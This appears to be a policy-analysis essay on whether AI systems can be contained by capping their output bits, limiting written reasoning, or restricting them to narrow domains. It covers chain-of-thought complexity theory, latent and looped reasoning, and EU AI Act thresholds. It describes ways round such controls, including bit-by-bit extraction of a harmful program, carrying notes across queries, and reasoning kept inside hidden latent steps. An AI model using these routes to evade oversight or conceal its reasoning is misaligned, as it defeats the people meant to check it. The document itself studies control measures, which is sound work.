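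This theorem gives the minimum rate of information needed to keep an unstable process steady. If the error doubles every hour, the controller needs just over 24 bits a day, far more than an oracle limited to one yes-or-no answer a day could supply. If it doubles once a year, just over one bit a year is enough. Someone who wants the process to fail needs no information. Companies and governments don't follow such simple equations, but many of their problems develop slowly, so an adviser might steer them with very few bits.

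### Small messages with large effects

On the night of April 18, 1775, two lanterns in a Boston church steeple signaled to people across the river that British troops were leaving the city by water. One lantern would have meant they were leaving by land. For anyone who already knew that the troops were on the move, the signal carried one bit. Riders set out to raise the alarm, and by morning armed colonists were waiting along the route. The message could be short because Paul Revere had agreed on the code in advance, and because the riders and militia were ready to act.

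Even a one-bit answer from an AI can have a large effect if people have already arranged for something to act on it. A bank might let a model reply only "approve" or "refuse" to each payment and have software carry out the decision. With a million payments a day, the model would send up to a million bits a day, and nobody would look at most of them. Each decision would be small, but a consistent bias against one business could ruin it.

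For a single question, a cap limits how many outcomes a system can choose among. If people's reaction to each answer is fixed, a ten-bit answer can select among at most 1,024 outcomes. The system can't cause a disaster through its choice if all of them are acceptable, but the cap doesn't stop it from choosing a disastrous one if there is one. Safety therefore depends on somebody checking every possible answer. Reviewing 1,024 answers at one a minute takes about 17 hours, which is feasible for an important question. At the same rate, the million projects in Armstrong's example would take nearly two years without a break. The reviewer also has to foresee how people will respond to each answer, which is much harder than reading it.

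### Ten bits per second

People combine low output with general capability. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate human output at about 10 bits per second. Their method is to count how many different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. A fast typist produces two words of five letters per second, and English carries about one bit per letter:

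$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{letters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{letter}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it doesn't count. Meister also explained the result to The Transmitter by saying that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and $\log_2 1{,}000$ is about 10.

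People don't seem to be limited by how fast their fingers move. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, which works out at 11.8 bits per second for perception alone. Zheng and Meister collected similar estimates for many other activities.

| Activity | Bits per second |
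|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft, a fast strategy game, professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

These rates differ by a factor of ten, and the rate for speaking is three times the rate for listening, so 10 bits per second is only a rough value. The precision hardly matters to Zheng and Meister, who ask why people use so little of the roughly one billion bits per second their senses take in.

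The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but accepted the low figure for conscious tasks. Sauerbrei and a colleague later published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, which *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) cites as an example of resistance to the estimate. Zheng and Meister had considered unconscious processing, but mainly as a way of learning. They calculated that kittens raised among vertical stripes had learned only about two bits of information from the stripes. That calculation doesn't answer Sauerbrei's objection, which is about the moment-to-moment control of muscles.

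This dispute matters less for a language model, which has no body to control. The fair comparison is with what a person can convey in words, where the critics and Zheng and Meister largely agree. A chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second, at around four letters per token, puts out about 200 bits per second if each letter counts as one bit, as it did for the typist. An operator could cut that by 95% and the chatbot would still match an expert typist, and people have started wars and emptied bank accounts by communicating at that speed.

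*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) offers an explanation of how so few bits can produce such rich behavior. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn next. Practiced movements, the sense of touch and the cube's own mechanism take care of the rest. Conversation is similar, because a short sentence draws on language and history the speakers already share. An AI's output can be equally brief if it directs a robot that keeps its own balance, or staff who already have a detailed plan and only need to hear whether to begin. Zheng and Meister make the same point about paralyzed people, who could direct a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken words if it handled the details of each movement.

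Jiang also points out that these estimates come from behavior produced through an ordinary body, so they don't show how much faster the activity inside might be. A person's output rate can change without any change in the person. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people conveyed about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 with a brain-computer interface. Near the end of his life, the physicist Stephen Hawking twitched a cheek muscle to write one or two words a minute, roughly a hundredth of a fast typist's rate. He still published research on black holes, with help from software that predicted his next word and from colleagues who could work out the details.

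In 2019 DeepMind limited its StarCraft program AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, so that it couldn't win through inhuman speed. AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8% of active players. The result shows that choosing actions well can make up for acting slowly, though StarCraft is a single game and the limit was generous compared with allowing a system only yes-or-no answers.

### What the user loses

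If the same people and machines receive its answers, an oracle with a tighter cap on output can steer events less precisely. It is also less useful, because an answer helps users in the same way that it steers them, by selecting one course of action out of many. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds works and a laboratory tests them in random order. An oracle needs ten bits to identify the compound, and with one bit it can identify only the half of the list that contains it.

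| Answer | Average number of tests if the answer is right | Average number of tests if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | 256.5 | 768.5 |
| Ten bits | 1 | 513 |

With no oracle, the laboratory needs 512.5 tests on average. A correct one-bit answer saves 256 tests, and a false one adds 256. A correct ten-bit answer is far more useful, and a false one adds only half a test on average, because the laboratory finds out immediately. A false one-bit answer does more damage because it takes longer to check, so a developer who looked only at the number of bits would choose the wrong oracle.

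A cap on each answer also does little to stop users who want something dangerous. They could ask for a harmful program one bit at a time, starting with whether the first bit is a 1. A program of 1,250 bytes would take 10,000 questions, and a script sending three a second would finish in under an hour. To prevent this, the operator would have to limit the number of questions or refuse questions of this kind. Anthropic caps total data flow for a different purpose. It said in a May 2025 security statement that it limits how fast data can leave the servers holding its models, to make the models harder to steal.

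The system could not answer all 10,000 questions correctly without working out a program that runs. Limiting each reply to one bit makes that no harder, as long as the system can do the intermediate steps without outputting them.

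## Does a model that may write less also reason less?

A model that can't write down intermediate steps has to finish its reasoning before it produces the first token of its answer. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, passes the text through its layers only once before producing that token, so a model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of arithmetic however many steps the question needs.

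Results move only upward through those layers. Each layer can use only what lower layers computed for the current token and for earlier ones. But a written token comes out of the top layer and goes into the bottom one on the next pass, so a result that took 80 layers to work out becomes the starting point for 80 more.

Suppose that someone puts five cups, A to E, in a row and repeatedly swaps the cups in two positions.

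| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 4 | B D C A E |
| 3 and 5 | B D E A C |
| 1 and 4 | A D E B C |

A model that writes out each row only has to make one swap at a time, so the same small network can follow four swaps or a thousand. The order of the swaps matters. Making the first swap last would give D B E A C, so the model can't get the answer by counting how often each position moved.

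A model that answers at once could take a shortcut. Any two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so one layer could combine the swaps in pairs, the next could combine those results in pairs, and ten rounds would cover a thousand swaps. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so a network could store the result of combining any two rearrangements in a table of 14,400 entries. Eighty layers should be plenty if the model learns this method in training. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that shallow transformers can learn shortcuts of this kind, but the shortcuts were brittle on sequences unlike those in training.

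### What circuit theory says

To find out which problems have such shortcuts, theorists compare transformers to circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input. The number of gates must also grow polynomially with the input length (as its square or cube, for example). The gates may compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. TC0 lies inside P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

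*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), reports that a transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0, the class solvable by small, fixed-depth circuits with majority gates. The usual proof builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and joins these circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the combined circuit is too. The majority gates compute the averages that attention takes over many tokens.

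How much do written steps add? Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, answered this for an input of $n$ tokens and $t$ written steps:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2)$$

$\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with $t$ written steps. $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t$ steps. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer with a movable head and a tape for memory. The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors.

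For the left side, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, writing one token per machine step. Each token records what the machine wrote on its tape and which way the head moved. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote at that step. The tokens therefore provide memory as well as extra steps.

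| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | Little or nothing more |
| About $n$ | Also any problem of tracking a system with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P |

By this theory, capping a model's written reasoning at fifty tokens limits it about as much as banning written reasoning, because the cap doesn't grow with the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't name any reasoning problem that would benefit even from a number of steps that grows logarithmically with the problem's size.

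Other researchers reached similar results with different methods. Guhao Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that written steps let a transformer of fixed size evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations, which it probably can't do without them. Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer can imitate any circuit with $T$ gates by writing $T$ steps, even when it stores each internal number with a fixed number of bits.

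These theorems idealize transformers in several ways. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, attention picks out certain earlier tokens, weights them equally, and can't look at the current token. The normalization step works on a chosen part of the model's internal numbers, and those numbers need more digits as the text gets longer. The upper limits hold with or without most of these features. But the theorems concern the best possible weights, which training may never find, and they require a correct answer on every input of every length. A real model can fail this standard and still be very useful if it handles most inputs of ordinary length.

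### Which of these limits have mathematicians proved?

Written steps provably help a transformer whose internal numbers have a fixed number of bits. If it must answer at once, it can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Tracking five cups is not in AC0, but Li and colleagues showed that the same kind of transformer can do it with written steps.

If we assume, more realistically, that precision grows slowly with the length of the text, the limit becomes TC0 and the argument depends on a conjecture. Most theorists believe that tracking five cups isn't in TC0 either, but nobody had proved it when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026. They list as open even the much weaker claim that TC0 differs from P. So every problem in P might have a shallow parallel shortcut, though hardly anyone expects this.

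AI systems have since proved several lower bounds that experts thought were decades away. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reviewed some of them on November 25, including a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Aaronson now expects a proof that P differs from NP before long. He doesn't mention TC0, but this is only weak evidence that the question was still open, since new proofs were appearing almost daily. Earlier that month, *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli et al., 2026) reported that the best known lower bound for any problem in P on circuits of unrestricted depth was about $3.5n$ gates. To show that a problem is outside TC0, a proof would have to rule out circuits with any polynomial number of gates, but only those of fixed depth.

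In 2024 Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a limit on transformers directly, without relying on the conjecture. They showed that a transformer with $L$ layers can apply $L$ functions one after another only if its width grows as a power of the input length. A far smaller network can do this if it writes out intermediate steps. No one has yet proved whether an enormously wide network could always make up for not writing those steps.

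### Accuracy and the number of tokens

On easy problems, a few written tokens provide most of the benefit of full written reasoning. Silei Xu and colleagues at Zoom tested this in 2025 on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. They asked two models to answer immediately, to write drafts of at most five words per step, or to write out their full reasoning. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

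| Model | No steps | Short drafts | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% (1) | 91.1% (44) | 95.4% (205) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% (1) | 91.4% (40) | 95.8% (190) |

A cap of fifty tokens would have lowered these models' accuracy by only about four percentage points, while a complete ban would have lowered it by more than thirty. This is consistent with the theory, because school arithmetic problems take only a few steps.

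Harder problems need far more. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can switch long reasoning on or off, which allows a comparison within one model. These are Alibaba's 2025 results for the largest version, in percent:

| Test | Long reasoning on | Long reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 70.7 | 35.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.1 | 62.9 |
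| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 92.7 | 89.2 |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so long reasoning helped the model solve about 17 more of them. The table probably understates the value of written steps, because the model could still put some working in its answer when long reasoning was off. General knowledge scores fell least, presumably because a model either remembers a fact or doesn't. Zayne Sprague and colleagues had also found in 2024 that written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and formal logic. On a broad knowledge test, up to 95% of its benefit came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the working.

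Returns also diminish as the budget grows. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported that the model's accuracy on mathematics rose with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens, so each equal gain required multiplying the budget by the same factor. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues kept a model reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. Its score on a 30-problem competition rose by two problems, from 50% to 57%.

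Microsoft's *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared nine models on tasks including mathematics, navigation, and calendar planning. Working step by step could help with all of these tasks, but the gains shrank as problems got harder, and using more tokens didn't always produce more correct answers. Aryo Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning made models worse at some tasks, such as counting objects in a description full of irrelevant numbers. An operator who halved a generous token budget might therefore notice little difference.

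Developers can also train a model to work within a cap. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck did this in 2025 with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers of a requested length. Their model had only 1.5 billion weights, yet it beat GPT-4o when both wrote reasoning of the same length. Accuracy under a sudden cap is therefore a poor guide to accuracy once developers have adapted to the cap.

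### What models can do without writing anything

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, measured how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. Greenblatt made models answer fairly easy competition problems immediately, then estimated how long a typical contestant would need for the problems each model would get right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best public model, reached 3.5 minutes, and the figure for the leading models had been doubling about every nine months. If the trend has continued, it would now be around nine minutes.

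The times are rough, because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate them instead of timing people. The gap between answering at once and reasoning in writing is still large. According to the evaluation group METR, the same model, with written reasoning and tools, could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person five hours, although METR's tasks differ from Greenblatt's.

Greenblatt also asked models questions that require them to recall one fact and use it to find the next, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) In results from January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of questions with two links and 34% of those with three. GPT-4, from 2023, answered about 10% and 4%. With four links, every model was at or near chance. The model has to find each fact in a later layer than the one before,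 so it can fail because it runs out of layers or because the later layers don't hold the fact it needs.

Meaningless tokens in the prompt can help too. When Greenblatt added a string of numbers after each problem, Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems rose from 45% to 51% without the model writing out any reasoning. Repeating the problem several times raised the score by the same amount. Extra tokens give the network more positions at which to work in parallel, but they carry no result from the top layer back to the bottom, so in theory they don't let a transformer solve problems outside TC0. Greenblatt told the model that the numbers gave it extra space to process the problem, so that wording might account for some of the gain. The gain from repeating the problem suggests that the wording isn't the whole explanation.

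Training can also teach a model to do internally the steps it used to write out. In 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million weights, to write out its working when multiplying, then gradually removed the written steps as training continued. The model learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers without written working, with up to 99% accuracy, whereas ordinary training without steps had failed beyond four digits. A ban on writing would give developers a reason to try this with other skills, though multiplication is a favorable case because it follows a single fixed procedure.

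### How much a token can carry

A written token passes far less information to the next step than the network's internal state holds. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits per token. In a small model whose internal state for each token has 2,048 values of 16 bits each, that state occupies $2{,}048 \times 16 = 32{,}768$ bits, more than 1,900 times as much.

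That ratio exaggerates the difference in usable information. Engineers routinely round internal values to eight bits with little loss of accuracy, so half of those bits can't matter much. Many of the values also vary together, and later layers respond only to some of the patterns in them. Slightly different states usually lead to the same next token, because otherwise the network couldn't tolerate small errors.

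A 2025 experiment by Yuri Kuratov and colleagues gives a rough estimate of usable capacity. They searched for a single input vector, a list of numbers that takes the place of one token, from which Llama-3.1-8B would reproduce a whole passage. The longest passage it reproduced had 1,568 tokens. If ordinary text carries about four bits per token, that is around 6,300 bits, or a tenth of the 65,536 bits that this model's vector occupies. This estimate is too high for a reasoning model, which has to produce a useful vector in one pass, whereas the researchers tuned each vector to a known passage.

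A token also carries less than its maximum, since most words are fairly predictable. Attention passes on more information by giving each pass access to the internal numbers of earlier tokens. The 17-bit limit applies to the route from the top layer back to the bottom, which latent reasoning is meant to widen.

### Reasoning without tokens

Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta published an early version, called Coconut, in December 2024. While the model reasons, software feeds the numbers from its top layer directly into its bottom layer as the next input, so the model doesn't choose a token. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to writing tokens and gives its answer. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 to reason this way and compared it with the same model trained to answer at once or to write out its steps.

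| Test | No steps | Latent steps | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 16.5% | 34.1% | 42.9% |
| Simple logic (ProntoQA) | 93.8% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Logic that needs planning (ProsQA) | 76.7% | 97.0% | 77.5% |

In arithmetic, latent steps recovered about two thirds of what written steps added, but they did much better than written steps on the planning test. In that test, the model has to find a chain of statements that leads to the right conclusion among many that lead nowhere. A list of numbers can keep several paths open, while a written token commits the model to one. CODI, a 2025 method that trains a model to imitate its own written reasoning in latent form, closed most of the gap in arithmetic. GPT-2 scored 43.7% with CODI and 44.1% with written steps, but a Llama model with a billion weights reached only about nine tenths of its score with written steps.

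Looped models instead run the same layers several times before producing each token. The best known is Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). They trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights on 7.7 trillion tokens, usually with four loops. These matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion weights on many tests. In controlled experiments, looping didn't increase the number of facts a model could store, but it made the model better at combining them.

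Very small looped networks do well on puzzles with strict rules without writing any steps. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) gives two examples, HRM and TRM, which solve Sudoku, mazes and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. TRM has seven million weights and solved 45% of the first ARC-AGI set in 2025, more than several leading language models of the time. Its developer trained it separately for each kind of puzzle, so its results are weak evidence on whether latent steps could replace written ones in a general model.

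In theory, latent steps are at least as powerful as written ones. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer can perform any deterministic computation that written steps allow, in the same number of rounds. When the number of rounds grows only logarithmically, looped models can do strictly more. With the cups, each loop can combine every pair of rearrangements at once, so ten loops can handle a thousand swaps, whereas ten written tokens add only ten steps. But a fixed number of loops, such as Ouro's four, only makes the network a few times deeper and leaves it inside TC0.

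Leading models still write so much probably in part because people have written down an enormous number of worked solutions for models to imitate, while nobody has a library of latent ones. Another reason is that reinforcement learning, which greatly improved written reasoning, had not brought substantial gains to latent reasoning by early 2026, according to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026). Ordinary methods reward only the final output, so they don't indicate which internal step was useful. The paper proposes rewarding the whole series of latent steps and reports that this improves reasoning in looped models. If such methods succeed in large models, a cap on written tokens would no longer cap reasoning, and an operator would have to limit the number of loops or the total computation used for each answer instead.

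### Hidden working and the visible answer

Capping only the length of a model's answer leaves its reasoning intact, because the model can reason in tokens that it discards before the final answer. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) calls these "scratchpad" tokens. For example, a model asked whether cup A is first among several cups could write a thousand rows about the cups in its scratchpad and then reply only "yes".

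A limit on the scratchpad alone doesn't work much better, because the reasoning can move into the answer. In 2025 Wenjie Ma and colleagues gave a reasoning model an empty scratchpad already marked as finished, so it went straight to its solution. When limited to about 700 tokens in total, the model scored 51.3% on a set of competition problems this way, compared with 28.9% when it used the scratchpad normally. It still wrote out its solution step by step, and it wasted fewer tokens on false starts.

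Even if both the answer and the scratchpad are strictly capped, a user can extend the model's reasoning by asking repeated questions. Five cups can be in 120 different orders, so seven yes-or-no answers are enough to record their order. Suppose a model can follow ten swaps without writing anything. A user could ask seven questions to get the order after the first ten swaps, then include that order and the next ten swaps in the next seven questions. Following a thousand swaps this way would take 700 questions. The user's notes would replace the scratchpad, and each answer would still be only one bit long.

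## Could such limits be defined, enforced and kept?

A user can partly undo a cap on a model's bandwidth by carrying notes from one question to the next. Other programs can partly undo a restriction to one subject by supplying the skills the model lacks. Anyone who proposes such limits therefore has to say what help the model may get from users and other programs, and several people who have proposed them admit that they can't fully answer this.

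### Building specialists on purpose

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest full description of a thing), Drexler (2015) assumed that AI systems would one day write better AI systems, and asked how people could use them before anyone knew how to make them safe. Under his plan, people would first have such a system write the smallest program that can still learn anything. Facts take up space, so the program would hold very few of them, and however intelligent it was, it couldn't work out missing facts, such as the vocabulary of Chinese, by reasoning.

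People would then teach each copy of this empty learner one subject, using material they had audited. A second round of compression would remove whatever the subject didn't need. Each specialist would start every task from the same saved state, so it couldn't build up knowledge across tasks. It would accept and produce only mathematical expressions, engineering specifications or something equally restricted.

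Nobody has built an empty learner, meaning a model that can learn new subjects well but contains few facts. Today's language models get both their ability to learn and their facts from the same broad text. A little training on sequences of brackets helps a network learn English, but no network has become a strong general learner from brackets alone. Without an empty learner, a developer has to start from a model that already contains knowledge outside the permitted domains.

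A specialist in aircraft structures is of little use by itself, so Drexler would connect several specialists. One would chat with the customer, another would turn the conversation into a physical specification, and others would generate designs and test them in simulation. None of them would need any knowledge of politics. But Drexler also acknowledges that enough connected specialists could amount to a system with no effective limits, so these techniques can't ensure safety by themselves.

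In 2019 Drexler extended the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes advanced AI as a growing collection of separate services, including services that develop new ones. Society could then have all the abilities people associate with superintelligence without any one system having broad goals. The writer Gwern Branwen had already made the standard objection in 2016. A system that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act, so a competitor who lets a system act on its own will be faster and cheaper. A system that chooses its own experiments should also learn better. Drexler answers that a company can fully automate a job and still give the system a fixed task, budget and deadline.

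Companies do now assemble systems from parts, but they often put a general language model at the center, as when Claude ran specialist protein models. Microsoft's plans show how easily this happens. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", which would mostly be specific to one domain, such as medicine, and have limited autonomy. Earlier that year, Microsoft had reported a diagnostic system that solved 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases. Practicing doctors, who had to work without colleagues or reference books, averaged 20%. The system had an existing language model play a panel of doctors who debated which test to order next, and it did best with OpenAI's o3, a general model. A hospital may well be satisfied with a product that is restricted to medicine, but the model inside it is still general.

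### Restricting combinations, or a single skill

The law could apply to combinations of capabilities that are dangerous together. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of all three. AlphaFold is very good at its task but narrow, while a chatbot that waits for instructions is general but not very autonomous. Aguirre would make developers who combine the three strictly liable, so that they pay for any harm even if they were careful, and would shield developers of more limited tools. Aguirre would also have governments cap the computing used to train and run models.

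Autonomy is easier to add to a model than generality or intelligence. A short program can feed a chatbot's answers back to it as new instructions and give it a web browser, so if a developer builds a general and intelligent model without autonomy, a customer may be able to add it in an afternoon. Liability deters this only if someone can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay for it. The cap on computation used to run a model is more promising, because it would slow a system down whoever had assembled it. It would also cover latent reasoning, because it applies to the model's arithmetic rather than the words it writes. But it would restrict every large system regardless of subject, so it would not be a limit on domains.

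A proposal called Bounded AI rests on the conjecture that a system could be strong enough in a few skills to deliver most of the benefits of superintelligence, but too weak in others to cause a catastrophe. AlphaFold is an encouraging example, though it delivers only a small part of those benefits. Many of the most valuable jobs, such as software engineering and medical research, need skills that could also do great damage. Supporters answer that people could hand over smaller parts of these jobs, check each result and stop the system in time. This would give up some of the benefit, and nobody has measured how much.

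In a note for the research organization Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests a narrower restriction, mainly on the ability to do AI research, because progress could become too fast for anyone to respond to once AI can fully automate its own development. Only an international project could do very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic technology such as engineered pathogens. Companies could do any other advanced work, and governments might subsidize AI for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation.

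MacAskill argues that the law could limit AI research ability without a precise boundary, just as it bans financial fraud without listing every form of it. Very few companies can afford the largest training runs, so inspectors could test each model at intervals during training or work inside the company.

The comparison with fraud is only partly reassuring, because fraud involves an intention to deceive, whereas a company can give a model this ability just by making it good at programming. When Anthropic's research model made protein software run about four times as fast, it did the same kind of engineering that speeds up AI research, but on models that biologists use. An inspector would have to decide whether that work counted as biology or AI development.

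A model that could only write software could still look for security holes, operate other programs and, given the data, train new models on subjects it knew nothing about, so confining it to that domain would leave many of the dangers in place. MacAskill also lists fine-tuning as a risk, because a customer could turn a permitted model into a forbidden one. Talkie learned to repair software after pretraining on text from before 1931, which is a reason to take that risk seriously.

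### Would unrestricted rivals win?

MichaelLatowicki, a former programmer who comments on an AI forum, starts from a complete ban and suggests that people could safely allow models that only prove theorems, models that learn to predict the world purely by observing it, and models that solve formal optimization problems. The predictors and the optimizers would have to stay separate, presumably because together they would make a planner. Latowicki concedes that any ability can be combined with others, and so proposes that an international agency hold most of the world's computing power and vet each experiment. Military establishments would probably refuse to take part.

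Most of the protection in this plan would come from the agency. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, make this objection in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They argue that a worldwide ban on all AI except theorem provers might work, but that the protection would come from the ban, not the theorem provers. They have also asked which theorem would stop someone else from building a dangerous system, and nobody has been able to name one. They suspect that narrow systems rarely change the world. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, had little effect on the economy, whereas ChatGPT led people to expect a large effect because it was more general.

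This year's mathematical results weaken the claim about narrow systems. A theorem can provide a faster algorithm or a way to break a cipher, so a system that only wrote proofs could matter a great deal to banks and governments, though it still wouldn't stop a rival laboratory. A theorem prover may also not be narrow internally, since AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model and general models produced most of the recent results.

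A better reply to MIRI is that governments may accept a ban more readily if it leaves them something valuable. Latowicki expects strictly regulated development to win support more easily than no AI at all. MacAskill similarly thinks companies would have little reason to cheat if they could still make large profits from permitted AI.

But generality is profitable too, so whoever ignores the limits gains an advantage over everyone who keeps them. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks this problem may be less hopeless than it looks. Carlsmith imagines two countries that can either rush to build superintelligence or hold back:

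| Who builds it | Chance of extinction | World order if people survive |
|---|---|---|
| Your country, first | 50% | Led by you |
| The other country, first | 60% | Led by them |
| Neither country rushes | 10% | Somewhere in between |

Suppose you value extinction at zero and a world led by your country at one. If the other country holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 times the value you place on the in-between order, so holding back is better if you value that order at more than about 0.56. If the other country rushes, you do better to rush too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, because each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would gain by cheating whatever the other did.

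The percentages are only illustrative, and Carlsmith notes that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway. The argument is also about slowing AI in general. It could apply to a promise to build only specialist AI if each side could see that the other was keeping it, which requires a definition that inspectors can apply.

### How European law recognizes a general model

The European Union's AI Act allows general-purpose models but puts special duties on the companies that provide them, so it has to define them. Its definition covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission decided that it couldn't feasibly list those tasks. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) instead treat a model as presumptively general-purpose if its training took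 more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its data in one number. A common estimate for language models is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model with a billion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality. It gives language a special place because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it holds that no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities.

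The guidelines apply the test to imaginary models, including these, each trained with $10^{24}$ operations:

| What the model does | Does it meet the criterion? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes text, after training on broad internet text | Yes | Probably |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models the weather | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | Yes, because it generates text | No, if it can do little else |
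| Writes music with sung lyrics | Yes, because it generates speech | No, if it can do little else |

The shortcut easily classifies chess and weather models, but not specialized models that produce words. The transcription model is exempt only if it can do little else, which somebody has to test. The Commission also counts computer code as text, so a large model that wrote only Lean proofs would meet the criterion, and its developer would have to argue for an exception.

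Regulators could instead measure generality directly. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research service, proposes a way to do this. The method, described in *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, tests a model in four areas, including comprehension and logical reasoning, and combines the results into one score. The score is closer than compute to the legal meaning of generality, but testing costs more than estimating compute, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests.

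The main change in 2026 has been in enforcement. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On August 24, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Amendments to the Act in July postponed several other rules, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives the threshold as $10^{23}$.

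The Act also has a higher threshold, $10^{25}$ operations, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risks. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described what is apparently this threshold as outdated, because dozens of models would soon exceed it. Experts and national governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one.

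### Does the European test fit the experiments?

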